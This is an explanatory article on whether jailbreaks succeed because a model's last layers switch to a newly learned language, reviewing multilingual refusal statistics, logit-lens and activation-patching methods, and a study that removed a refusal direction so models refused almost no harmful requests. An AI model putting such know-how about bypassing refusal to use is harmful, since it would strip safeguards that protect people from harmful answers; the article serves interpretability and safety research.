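# The logit lens and late changes of language as an explanation of jailbreaks

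## Jailbreaks, refusal and the inside of a language model

A jailbreak gets a language model to answer a harmful request that it would normally refuse. Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) argue in *Tongue-Tied* that some jailbreaks work because the model's last layers switch to words of a newly learned language, so the reply gets past safeguards built around English during training.

Their evidence for this mechanism comes from the logit lens, a technique that turns the numbers inside a model into words at each stage of the computation. The strength of this evidence depends on how a model gets from numbers to text, and on what a refusal is in a system that only predicts the next piece of text.

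### From tokens to text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Llama 3, a family of open models from Meta, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta included 28,000 of them to support languages other than English. Even common names can take several tokens. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one Llama model splits "Colosseum" into four.

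The model first looks up a vector for each token, that is, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3). It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers, 32 in the same model. Each layer has two parts. Attention lets a token position take in information from itself and from earlier positions, never from later ones. A feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Both parts add their output to what is already there, and Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, accordingly write a layer as two additions:

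$$h_i^{\text{mid},\,l} = h_i^{\,l-1} + \text{Attn}^{l}(h_{\le i}^{\,l-1}), \qquad h_i^{\,l} = h_i^{\text{mid},\,l} + \text{FFN}^{l}(h_i^{\text{mid},\,l})$$

Here $h_i^{\,l}$ is the hidden state, the vector for token position $i$ after layer $l$. Each layer adds to this vector, and the running sum is called the residual stream. Whatever an early layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it.

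After the last layer the model rescales the hidden state and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one column for every token in the vocabulary. The product is one score per token, its logit, and a token scores high when the hidden state points the same way as that token's column. A function called softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

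The relative probability of two tokens depends only on the difference between their logits. Suppose that after a harmful request the token "Sorry" has a logit of 12 and "Sure" has 10. "Sorry" is then about 7.4 times as probable ($e^2$). Adding three to the logit of "Sure" makes it about 2.7 times as probable as "Sorry". A modest change to the final hidden state can be enough to change how a reply begins.

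The software picks one token, either the most probable or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the whole network again. A chat window shows a finished reply, but even a one-sentence refusal takes a dozen or so runs, each with its own stack of hidden states to examine.

### Safety training and the ways around it

Developers first train a model to predict the next token across a large body of text. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) describes the usual steps after this pre-training as supervised fine-tuning and then safety alignment. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, more specific set of texts. Safety alignment, or safety training, aims to produce a model that declines harmful requests and still answers harmless ones. Such training can only adjust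 the network's weights so that, after a harmful request, the tokens of a refusal are more probable than the tokens of an answer. Some developers also screen the model's replies with a separate classifier, but the claim about late layers concerns the network itself.

People use "jailbreak" to mean different things. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses it for adversarial prompts that circumvent safety measures. The word often also covers requests that someone has only translated, with no trick in the wording. Upadhayay and Behzadan extend it to fine-tuning that weakens a model's refusals, and they cite earlier findings that a small number of adversarial examples can do this. The differences matter here because most of the evidence on language and refusal comes from translated requests in languages that the model learned, well or badly, during pre-training, whereas the late-layer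 claim is about a language added afterwards.

A low-resource language is one with little text in the training data. Developers seldom publish what that data contains, so researchers use proxies. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) use a language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They classify a language as high-resource if its share is above 1%, medium-resource from 0.1% to 1%, and low-resource below 0.1%. The boundaries are somewhat arbitrary. Swahili is low-resource on this scale but is in the third of four tiers in *Minionese* (2026), a benchmark of 18 languages.

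### How much refusal varies with language

Earlier research also found this gap. Atil and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of 30 languages by Deng and colleagues for the finding that adversarial requests draw more unsafe replies in lower-resource languages.

Aziz and colleagues tested three open models of seven to nine billion parameters on harmful and harmless requests in 23 languages. Overall, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource ones and 43.9% in low-resource ones. Between high- and low-resource languages, the refusal rate fell from 85.6% to 28.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 94.5% to 70.3% for Gemma-2-9B. In low-resource languages, the three models together refused 9.8% of harmless requests, so they still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones to some extent.

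Counting unsafe answers instead of refusals gives more mixed results. Atil and colleagues put 200 plainly worded harmful requests to six models in ten languages. Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers to 6% of them in English and 54% in Bengali. GPT-4o stayed between 3% and 8% in all ten languages. Claude Sonnet 4 had its highest rate, 6%, in English and Swahili, and its lowest, 1.5%, in Bengali. Those rates amount to twelve and three replies out of 200, so they are weak evidence for how Sonnet ranks across languages, but they do show that a large gap is not inevitable.

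Akinode and colleagues tested newer models and separated two outcomes that simpler scoring combines. They used a language model to classify each reply to a harmful request as a refusal, a harmful answer or an off-target reply. Off-target replies were usually a sign that the model had not understood the request. The figures below, in per cent of replies, compare English with the average of six African languages.

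| Model | Refused, English | Refused, African | Harmful, English | Harmful, African | Off-target, English | Off-target, African |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 models | 78.1 | 62.7 | 15.8 | 17.2 | 6.1 | 20.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 56.3 | 17.8 | 39.9 | 38.1 | 3.8 | 44.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.0 | 43.4 | 13.9 | 32.6 | 5.0 | 24.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.7 | 79.9 | 10.9 | 7.5 | 8.4 | 12.6 |
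| Gemma-3-27B | 64.8 | 75.5 | 26.1 | 15.6 | 9.1 | 8.9 |

On average, refusal fell by about 15 points and harmful answers rose by less than two, because nearly all of the lost refusals turned into replies that missed the point. In the extreme case, GPT-3.5, refusals collapsed but the rate of harmful answers hardly changed. Explaining why refusals disappear is therefore not enough to explain why jailbreaks succeed, since the model must also be competent enough to answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 does show the combination of lost refusals and competent answers that the late-layer claim requires. On one set of 100 directly translated requests, it gave harmful answers to 2% in English, 11% in Swahili and 58% in Yorùbá.

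Other tests found smaller differences between languages, or almost none. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that when government AI safety institutes from several countries tested two older open models in ten languages, safeguards in every language stayed within roughly 10–15% of the English result. Safeguards lagged slightly in Mandarin Chinese and Japanese as well as in Swahili, a pattern that scarcity of training text does not obviously explain. The main measure counted any safe and relevant reply as acceptable, not only refusals. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), which mixed English, Spanish and Chinese within prompts, GPT-5.4-mini refused between 97.4% and 99.5% of the time in all nine arrangements. Those are all high-resource languages, so the result does not show how the model would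 respond in Yorùbá.

The reliability of these numbers depends on who labels the replies. Akinode and colleagues had three native speakers per language check a sample, and their judge model agreed with the human majority on only 65% of replies, ranging from 57% in Amharic to 80% in Swahili. A rise of 1.4 points in harmful answers is too small to interpret at that level of error. *AfriGuard* (2026) reports low refusal of unsafe prompts in most of ten African languages with one automatic evaluator and higher rates with another, perhaps partly because the second could process longer texts. The drop in refusals that Aziz and colleagues found is more reliable. Their judge agreed with human labels on 92.5% of 600 replies, and a fall of 44 points is too large for that error rate to explain. However, their labels do not separate off-target replies from harmful answers, so the fall in refusals may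 overstate the rise in harm.

The finding to explain is that some models refuse far less often in some languages, and that some of those models then give usable harmful answers. This is narrower than the claim that safety fails outside English.

### Correlate, location and cause

An explanation based on a model's internals may identify a correlate of jailbreak success, a location in the network, or a cause. Researchers easily shift from one of these claims to another, often within a sentence.

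A correlate is an internal feature that accompanies successful jailbreaks. To qualify, a late change of language would have to be stronger or more frequent in runs that end in a harmful answer than in runs that end in a refusal, with the output language held fixed. A correlate can be useful, for instance as a warning signal, but it does not establish a cause. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal to illustrate this limit in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. If hidden states at some layer predict whether the model will refuse, a researcher may conclude that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it. Something in an earlier layer could affect both those hidden states and the refusal. For example, fine-tuning on a new language might weaken refusal in the middle of the network and separately strengthen the new language's tokens at the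 end. The late change would then accompany weaker refusal without causing it.

A location claim identifies which layers, token positions or components are responsible for an output. "The last layers" is a vague claim of this kind because it could refer to where information first becomes readable, where changing that information has the most effect, or where the words of the reply are formed. These can all be different layers.

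To call something a cause, a researcher has to change it and see the output change. Researchers have two standard ways to change a hidden state.

Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate it with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". The researcher runs both prompts, then runs the Colosseum prompt again, replacing the hidden state at one layer and position with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now produces "Paris", the copied state was enough to produce that answer in the new context. If it still produces "Rome", the information that distinguishes the two prompts was somewhere else. A single swap is weak evidence, so researchers repeat the procedure across layers, positions and many pairs of prompts. Researchers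 studying jailbreaks could copy states from a run that ended in refusal into one that ended in compliance, to find the layers where this restores refusal.

Steering adds a chosen vector to the hidden states while the model runs. With $v$ for a direction of length one and $\lambda$ for the strength of the push, steering and its counterpart, removal of the direction, look like this:

$$h \leftarrow h + \lambda v \qquad\qquad h \leftarrow h - v v^{\top} h$$

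Aziz and colleagues obtained such a direction by taking the difference between the average hidden state over harmful requests and the average over harmless ones. They computed it from requests in ten high-resource languages, then removed it at one layer after another while the models responded to harmful requests. When they removed it at the middle layers, Qwen2.5-7B refused almost nothing, and the other two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, refused less than 15% of the requests. Removing it at other layers had much less effect. The experiment bears on all three questions, since the direction separates harmful from harmless requests, removing it matters most at certain depths, and its removal changes the model's behavior.

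Even so, it does not identify a single place where refusal happens. Joshi and colleagues point out that this kind of intervention supports a claim about the conditions in which it was tested, but leaves open whether another mechanism exists or whether the result carries over to new jailbreaks. In Llama-3.1-8B the removal worked best at layer 10 of 32, which does not rule out a failure near the end of the network. A refusal prepared in the middle layers still has to pass through some twenty more layers before it becomes words, and something there could in principle stop it.

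## How the logit lens reads a hidden state

A model normally converts only its last hidden state into token scores. The logit lens applies the same conversion after every layer, which lets a researcher see the candidate tokens and their probabilities at each depth. Northeastern University's *Week 1*, a page of course notes on interpretability, traces the prompt "Miles Davis plays the". The top token is "thing" in an early layer, then "jazz", then "horn", and finally "trumpet".

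### The formula

For the hidden state $h_l$ after layer $l$, the lens reading is

$$p_l = \text{softmax}\big(W_U \cdot \text{norm}(h_l)\big)$$

The innermost step, norm, is the model's final normalisation. In many recent models it divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, then multiplies each entry by a constant learned in training. The other two steps, multiplying by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ (written here with one row per token) and applying softmax, are the same ones that produce the model's ordinary output. Because the logit lens uses only the model's existing parameters, it needs no extra training or tuning.

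This example uses a made-up model with three tokens and hidden states of two numbers, and leaves out normalisation for now. The token vectors are (2, 0) for "flower", (0, 2) for "花", which is Chinese for flower, and (1, 1) for "the". Suppose the hidden state after some layer is (1.5, 0.5). The logit of "flower" is 2 × 1.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 3, while "花" gets 1 and "the" gets 2. Softmax turns these logits into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The next layer adds (−1, 1), which makes the state (0.5, 1.5) and the logits 1, 3 and 2. The probabilities of "flower" and "花" are now swapped, and a plot of the readings would show a switch from English to Chinese within one layer.

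Normalisation matters because hidden states differ in length from layer to layer. The state (3, 1) points the same way as (1.5, 0.5) but is twice as long. Without normalisation, "flower" would have a probability of 0.87 in the longer state and 0.67 in the shorter one. Dividing each state by its root mean square first gives 0.63 in both. A researcher who skips this step may mistake a longer vector for a more confident prediction. The formula in the Northeastern notes omits normalisation, while *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) includes it.

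At the last layer, the logit lens formula is the same one the model uses to compute its output, so the reading must match the real output. Researchers can use this to check their code. A mismatch can arise because some software returns the last hidden state already normalised, and a researcher who doesn't notice will normalise it again. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count characters, avoids this by normalising a vector only if it hasn't just come out of a normalisation step.

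Earlier layers offer no such check. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, derive the lens from the model's full computation. With $u_k$ for whatever layer $k$ adds to the residual stream, the final logits are

$$W_U \cdot \text{norm}\Big(h_l + \sum_{k>l} u_k\Big)$$

The logit lens sets every remaining $u_k$ to zero, so a reading is what the model would output if all later layers added nothing. This never happens in an actual run. If the later layers add roughly the same large vector every time, leaving it out distorts the reading. Alternatives such as the tuned lens learn a correction for each layer.

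### What the lens showed in GPT-2

A pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, introduced the method in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*. The post applies it to the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, which has 48 layers, as the model predicts each token in part of the GPT-3 paper's abstract. In the first layers, the top tokens were sometimes nonsense. In later layers, they were first roughly the right kind of token, such as the right part of speech, and then better guesses, often close to the final output well before the last layer.

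The individual readings are more uneven than that summary suggests. After "GPT-3, an", the early guesses included "enormous" and "massive". After "an aut", the model guessed "oreceptor" before "oregressive", which completes "autoregressive". After "model with 175", its guess changed from "million" to a comma. The next word in the paper is "billion", so the later layers replaced one wrong answer with another.

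In one of the post's examples, the text used the phrase "when people say plasma" and then began to repeat it. GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma" the second time, but the word ranked low until the very last layers, even though the earlier occurrence was available to the model all along. This matters for claims about late layers because the lens showed only when "plasma" became readable as the next word, which can be much later than when the model has the information it needs.

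The post also shows how the choice of comparison can change the conclusion. It first concluded that GPT-2 discards its input almost at once, because after a single layer the readings already resembled the final output far more than the input. To measure this, nostalgebraist had compared every layer with the output using KL divergence, a number for how much one probability distribution differs from another. Two readers suggested comparing the same hidden states with the input instead. The jump after the first layer then looked far smaller, and input tokens often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000.

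### Why intermediate states are readable at all

Training optimizes only a model's final output, so nothing directly forces the intermediate states into a form the unembedding can decode. Suppose one layer of the three-token model rotated the vector by 90 degrees and a later layer rotated it back. Between those layers, (1.5, 0.5) would become (−0.5, 1.5), and the lens would give "花" a probability of 0.87. But the model would have lost no information and could still output "flower".

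nostalgebraist gives two reasons why models tend not to do this. A layer adds its output to the existing state, so the state stays as it is unless the layer has learned to change it. Rotating the whole vector would take a large and very specific addition. Training also usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favors many small changes over a single big one. Together these tend to keep all the layers working in the same coordinates, with a state that moves gradually towards the output.

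It doesn't matter which coordinates the layers share. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. The unembedding would rotate too, so the lens readings would also stay the same. A problem arises only when different layers use different coordinates. Nothing guarantees that they use the same ones, and according to Belrose and colleagues, nostalgebraist found in 2021 that the simple lens extracted little of use from the GPT-Neo family of models.

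### Direct logit attribution

The lens shows a running total. Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can also look at the separate entries, by applying the unembedding to each term instead of the whole sum. For a model with $L$ layers, with $h_0$ for the token's initial vector and again without normalisation:

$$W_U h_L = W_U h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} W_U u_k$$

This is called direct logit attribution. In the three-token model, the update (−1, 1) contributes −2 to the logit of "flower", +2 to "花" and nothing to "the". These contributions equal the changes in the logits. A researcher can split a layer further, into its attention and feed-forward parts or into single attention heads, to see which raised or lowered a given token's logit.

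Normalisation complicates the addition because it divides by the length of the whole sum. A common solution is to measure that length in the actual run and treat it as fixed. *Direct logit attribution* (Wendler, 2024) leaves normalisation out for simplicity but notes that a linear approximation captures it well.

Wendler splits an attention head's effect on the logits into what the head's output contributes directly through the unembedding and everything that later layers do in response to that output. Direct logit attribution measures only the first term. Suppose layer 10 writes a signal that resembles no token, and layer 30 responds by adding (−1, 1). Direct logit attribution would credit the whole change of language to layer 30 and none to layer 10, even though removing layer 10's signal would prevent the change. We should therefore expect large contributions from late layers even when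 earlier layers determine the outcome.

### Choices that change the result

A 50-token prompt produces 1,600 hidden states in a 32-layer model. Researchers, including Lincroft and colleagues, usually display the readings as a grid of positions and layers, with the top token and one number in each cell. To follow the next token of the output, they read the last position, where the model predicts it. Other positions can hold different information. In Lincroft and colleagues' Eiffel Tower example, the top token at "Tower" after layer 20 is "France" and the third is "Paris", although the next word in the prompt is "is". A reading at one position is therefore weak evidence of whether the same information is present at another.

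Researchers also choose which depths to report. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, uses only the last ten layers because earlier readings can be poorly calibrated. This precaution is sensible, but a plot of those layers can't rule out relevant changes in earlier ones. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* reads each layer twice, before attention and before the feed-forward network, to narrow down which part changed a prediction.

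Which number a researcher plots matters just as much. The table below follows the three-token model through its change of language and adds a state halfway through.

| Measure | State (1.5, 0.5) | State (1, 1) | State (0.5, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "flower" | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Probability of "花" | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Logit of "花" minus logit of "flower" | −2 | 0 | +2 |
| Rank of "花" | 3 | tied | 1 |
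| Entropy, in bits | 1.20 | 1.58 | 1.20 |
| Probability of English, counting "the" | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over the tokens. It is a reasonable measure of how settled a prediction is, but it ignores which token has which probability, so it has the same value before and after the switch of language. A plot of entropy alone would show a brief rise in uncertainty but not the change of language.

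The difference between logits and probabilities is especially important for claims about late layers, because a steady rise in logits across many layers can look like a sudden change near the end when plotted as probability. Suppose a layer raises one token's logit by 3 and leaves the others unchanged. If the token's probability was 0.0001, it rises to 0.002, which still looks like zero on an ordinary plot. If it was 0.2, the same change in logit raises it to 0.83. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn about this effect in their advice on metrics in *How to use and interpret activation patching*.

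Probabilities also hide a layer's effect when it lowers the logit of an already improbable token, because the token's probability is near zero and can barely fall further. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of how models answer multiple-choice questions, uses logits partly to catch components that suppress an answer in this way. It also uses probabilities, because the scale of logits differs between models and because a token's logit can rise along with the logits of the whole vocabulary. Heimersheim and Nanda favor the difference between two tokens' logits because it cancels any shift that affects both equally.

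The choice between measuring probability and logit difference can change where an effect seems to be. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) patched feed-forward outputs in GPT-2 XL to find where the model recalls facts. The ratio used to express how strongly the effect concentrates on the last token of the subject was 4.33 with probability and 1.22 with logit difference. This experiment used patching rather than the logit lens, but both measures can also be used for a lens reading.

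Ranks avoid the problem of scale, but they change only when one token overtakes another. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) scores each layer by how often the correct token is among the top one, five or ten. A token in second place is a miss under the top-one score, and a token in eleventh place is a miss even under the top-ten score, though eleventh is still very high in a vocabulary of 128,000.

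To measure a language instead of a word, a researcher has to decide which tokens belong to it. At the halfway state in the table, "flower" and "花" are tied, but if "the" counts as English, English leads by two to one. Real vocabularies contain many harder cases, such as names, digits and fragments that occur in several languages. Measuring refusal raises the same problem, since "Sorry" can open a refusal or an ordinary apology. A longer list of tokens catches more relevant readings but also more accidental ones, and if one language's list is longer than the other's, that alone can make their scores differ.

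The lens also has difficulty with words of several tokens, because it gives probabilities for the next token only. For "Colosseum", which has four tokens, a researcher usually tracks the first piece, which may also begin other words. Lincroft and colleagues note that the lens works best when the continuation is a single predictable token. This is a constraint for low-resource languages, where tokenisers tend to cut words into more and smaller pieces, some of which mean nothing alone.

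Averaging the readings over all the tokens in a reply also gives smoother curves, but it can hide the position that matters. Suppose a refusal token has a probability of 0.9 at the first position of a reply and 0.05 at each of the next nineteen. The average is about 0.09. For language, averaging biases the reading upward instead, because once a reply has begun in Chinese, the words already written make further Chinese words very likely. The average then mostly measures the model continuing in a language it has already started, and gives little information about how the reply began.

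### A real trajectory: the forbidden word

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, used the lens to study why a model uses a word it was told not to use, a problem that somewhat resembles refusal. The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose 28 layers are numbered 0 to 27. Rana wrote or collected 2,500 prompts with a natural one-word answer, such as the chemical symbol for gold, told the model not to use that word, and sampled 16 answers to each prompt. The model used the forbidden word in about 5% of samples when the word's probability without the instruction was below 0.2, and in 44% when it was 0.8 or more.

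Rana also had to make all the choices described above. To calculate how probable a word was without the ban, Rana added up the probabilities of its spellings, with and without capitals or a leading space. For the measurements inside the model, Rana tracked the word's first token and repeated the analysis on single-token words.

Over layers 22 to 27, the lens readings for runs in which the model used the forbidden word separated from those for runs in which it avoided the word. Lens probabilities alone can't rule out earlier differences in the logits that were too small to show up.

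Direct logit attribution gives some idea of what happened in the last layers. For prompts where the word was very likely to begin with, these were the contributions of layer 27 to its logit:

| Outcome | Attention | Feed-forward network | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success (word avoided) | −1.18 | +9.66 | +8.48 |
| Failure (word used) | −0.78 | +12.43 | +11.65 |

The last feed-forward network raised the forbidden word's logit by almost ten even when the model avoided the word. That increase is hard to interpret without knowing how much the network raised the logits of competing words, which may have gained just as much. The 3.17-logit difference between the groups is more informative. If the competing words gained equally in both groups, that difference would make the forbidden word about 24 times as probable relative to them.

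Rana also copied hidden states from runs without the instruction into runs with it. Up to layer 17, this changed the word's probability by less than 0.01. At layers 26 and 27, it raised the probability by 0.24 to 0.38 in successes and lowered it by 0.11 to 0.14 in failures, where the instruction had apparently made the word more likely. A large effect at the end is expected because the last hidden state determines the output, so the small effects before layer 18 are better evidence that the instruction acts late on the state that produces the answer. The instruction could still shape hidden states at other positions earlier, and attention could bring in the result later.

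These figures come from a corrected version of the paper. The first version's code normalised the last layer twice, and its patching reused states that earlier patches had altered. The first version reported that attention in layer 27 worked against the forbidden word more strongly in failures than in successes, but the corrected figures show the reverse. It also attributed 87.5% of failures to priming, meaning that naming the word made the model more likely to produce it. One sign of priming was that the model attended more to the forbidden word than to the negation. Rana then checked the successes for this sign and found it in 93% of them, compared with 90% of failures.

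## Where a model changes language between its layers

The "flower" and "花" in the three-token model come from a real experiment. When Llama-2, the predecessor of Llama 3, translates the French word "fleur" into Chinese, the lens shows "flower" in the middle layers and "花" only near the end, even though neither the prompt nor the answer contains English.

English is the pivot language here, meaning that its tokens dominate the middle-layer readings although the input and output are in other languages. A late language switch happens when the output language's tokens overtake the pivot's in the last layers. A pivot doesn't guarantee a late switch. Chinese tokens could replace English ones gradually over half the network, or not at all if the model never produces the Chinese word. A model whose middle layers already read as Chinese doesn't switch languages when it writes Chinese.

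Upadhayay and Behzadan's claim about jailbreaks concerns the switch. Most of the research on the subject was designed to study the pivot, so its evidence about the switch is often a by-product.

### The experiment on Llama-2

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama-2 in three sizes, with 32, 40 and 80 layers. Meta had trained these models on two trillion tokens of text, of which 89.7% was English and only 0.13% was Chinese, though that is still 2.6 billion tokens.

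They wrote prompts with one obvious next word so that they didn't have to sort the whole vocabulary by language. At the last position of each prompt, they tracked only the probabilities of the correct word in the output language and of its English counterpart. In the translation task, the prompt gave four words with their translations and then a fifth word without one. In the repetition task, the model had to copy a word within one language. In the cloze task, it had to fill a gap in a sentence, such as one describing something people give as a gift and find in gardens.

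To build their word lists, Wendler and colleagues found 139 single-token Chinese words in Llama-2's vocabulary that also had single-token English translations. They translated these into German, French and Russian and discarded every word that began with the same token as its English version. The French "photographier" and the English "photograph" both start with "photo", so a high probability for "photo" would not show which language it belonged to. This left 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words. Many of them took several tokens, so the researchers added up the probabilities of all the tokens that could begin the word. For "flower", these include "fl" and "flow", which also begin other words, so the sums can be somewhat too high.

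Wendler and colleagues found three phases in the translation and cloze tasks at all three model sizes. In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word nor the English one had any noticeable probability. The readings were close to random, with an entropy of about 14 bits, compared with 15 for an even spread over 32,000 tokens. Around the middle, the probability of the English word rose sharply and entropy fell to one or two bits. The probability of the Chinese word grew slowly, overtook that of the English word, and then rose steeply in the last five layers. In the 80-layer model, the phases covered roughly layers 1–40, 41–70 and 71–80.

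Those curves show probabilities, so the jump at the end could reflect a steadier rise in logits. The order of the phases is more certain than the abruptness of the last one.

German, French and Russian gave the same order, and so did Chinese in Mistral-7B, a model from a different developer. The one exception among the main languages was repetition in Chinese, where the Chinese word rose alongside the English one or faster. Wendler and colleagues suspect that tokenisation is the cause. All the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian words, and the detour through English seemed weaker where the model had a token for the whole word. An equally plausible factor is that copying a token takes less work than translating it.

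### English words or shared concepts

The logit lens can only represent a state in terms of tokens, and a state that belongs to no language will still be closer to some tokens than to others. English tokens in its output therefore don't establish that Llama-2 works in English and translates at the end, though that is the obvious interpretation.

A small example shows how this could mislead. Suppose the first number of a hidden state records how active the concept of a flower is, and the second records the language, with negative values for English and positive ones for Chinese. Let the token vectors be (2, −1) for "flower" and (1, 1) for "花". The English token has the larger first number because the English word was far more common in the training data. The state (1.5, 0) then contains the concept but no language, and "flower" gets a logit of 3 while "花" gets 1.5. If these are the only two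 tokens, the lens assigns "flower" a probability of 0.82. If a late layer adds (0, 1.5), the logits swap and "花" has the probability of 0.82. A plot would show an English phase and a late language switch, although the model never translated anything out of English.

Wendler and colleagues favor this second interpretation, in which the model works with shared concepts that happen to lie nearer to English tokens. Their main evidence is a measure they call token energy, which captures how much of a hidden state points towards tokens of any kind. With $u_t$ for the unembedding vector of token $t$, it is

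$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\text{mean of } \cos^2(h, u_t) \text{ over all tokens } t}{\text{mean of } \cos^2(u_s, u_t) \text{ over all pairs } s, t}$$

A value of 1 would mean that the hidden state lies as close to the tokens as they typically lie to one another. In the 80-layer model, the root mean square of $E$ stayed around 0.2 until layer 70, then rose to 0.3 as the readings changed from English to Chinese. During the English phase, then, most of the state pointed in directions that hardly affect the next token. Those directions, which the lens can't detect, could hold the context or the intended output language. The middle layers therefore probably contain more than an English word awaiting translation. The rest could be a language-neutral concept, but low token energy doesn't establish that.

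Activation patching provides more direct evidence that concepts and languages are separable. *RomanLens* (Saji, Husain and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from earlier work by Dumas and colleagues. The researcher runs several prompts that translate "elephant" between various languages, averages the hidden states at the last token of the word, and inserts the average into a prompt that translates "sun" from French into Hindi. Dumas and colleagues concluded that the model handles the concept and the output language separately, so that inserting the states from early enough layers onwards produces "elephant" in Hindi. If the inserted states also carried the output language, the answer should come out in the wrong language.

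In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) defend the other view. They had four large open models write 720 sentences per language, rather than single words, and checked whether the English equivalent of each generated word appeared in the readings at that position. When Llama-3.1-70B wrote in French about a boat on a lake, the nouns for water, lake and sun first appeared in English, while "du" and "le" did not. Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first across the models, but prepositions, articles and conjunctions seldom did in Llama and Aya-23.

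For Mandarin, the readings contained an English equivalent for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B. Some equivalents in European languages are ambiguous because words such as "water" are spelled the same in Dutch and English. The measure is also lenient, because it counts a word if the English equivalent appears in just one layer, whether or not it influenced the output.

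Schut and colleagues therefore also tried steering. They computed vectors for topics, such as animals, from sentences in five languages and added them while the models generated text. A trial succeeded if the target word appeared in the output and the text stayed coherent. Vectors from English sentences generally worked best, even better than vectors from the language the model was writing in. They argue that if concepts were fully shared across languages, the language of the sentences shouldn't matter.

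That argument has a gap, because these models know English best, so English sentences may give a less noisy estimate of the same shared concept. Schut and colleagues also found that the vectors for one topic were fairly similar across languages, and that blending the hidden states for the same fact in two languages mostly changed the answer's language and not its accuracy. Both results are consistent with shared concepts and a separate component for language. Schut and colleagues also cite work by Wu and colleagues in which English vectors matched or only slightly outperformed vectors from the target language.

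Schut and colleagues suggest that the disagreement comes partly from the tasks, because a prompt with one correct next word differs from open-ended writing. They also note that a model may encode a concept in a shared form without using that form when it writes. On the evidence so far, shared concepts with a bias towards English explain more of the results than English words do, at least for nouns and verbs. If the model works with shared concepts, then in a late language switch the last layers choose a word for the first time instead of translating an English word that the model has already chosen, and the logit lens shows English partly because of where the English tokens lie.

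### Models with other pivots

If English dominates the middle layers because it dominated the training data, a different mix of data should change the readings. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (Trinley, Nakai and colleagues, 2025) compares three models on word translation among 13 languages. Cohere trained the first, Aya-23-8B, on a more balanced mix and tuned it to follow instructions in 23 languages. Llama 3.1-8B is the English-dominated comparison. Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B is a version of Llama-2 with about 20,000 tokens added to its vocabulary and further training on a large body of Chinese text.

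When Aya-23 translated from English into Chinese, several languages appeared in layers 20 to 27, including Japanese, which was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Trinley and colleagues attribute this to the relationship between the languages. Chinese and Japanese share many characters, so some of the apparent Japanese may come from overlapping tokens, although the dataset keeps such overlap small. English was still the strongest language in Aya-23. In Llama, English was the strongest language through most of the network, and Chinese appeared only in the final layers.

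English was the input language in that example, so the prompt could partly explain its strength in the middle layers. Across 54 translation tasks, however, the output language influenced the readings more than the input language did. Of the 13 languages, 12 had significantly different readings when they were the output language, and 7 did when they were the input language. The lens formula that Trinley and colleagues give omits the final normalisation, which makes differences in probability between layers harder to compare.

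Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, found an even more mixed picture when they counted the languages in which middle layers gave the correct meaning of a word during translation. English was the most common in Llama-3.1-8B, with 48.5% of these correct readings, and accounted for 30.7% in Aya-23-8B. Most of the rest came from other languages with plenty of training text, and the mix depended little on the target language. Describing the language of the middle layers as English is therefore a simplification, even for Llama.

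Chinese-LLaMA-2 is the most informative model for the claim about jailbreaks, because its developers added most of its Chinese after the original training. When it translated from English into Chinese, Chinese was the leading language in most of the layers. A language learned later can therefore change the middle of the network as well as the end. This took a large amount of Chinese text, and a short round of fine-tuning may not change the middle layers as much. Chinese was also the output language in this example, so the result doesn't show whether Chinese would act as the pivot between, say, French and Korean.

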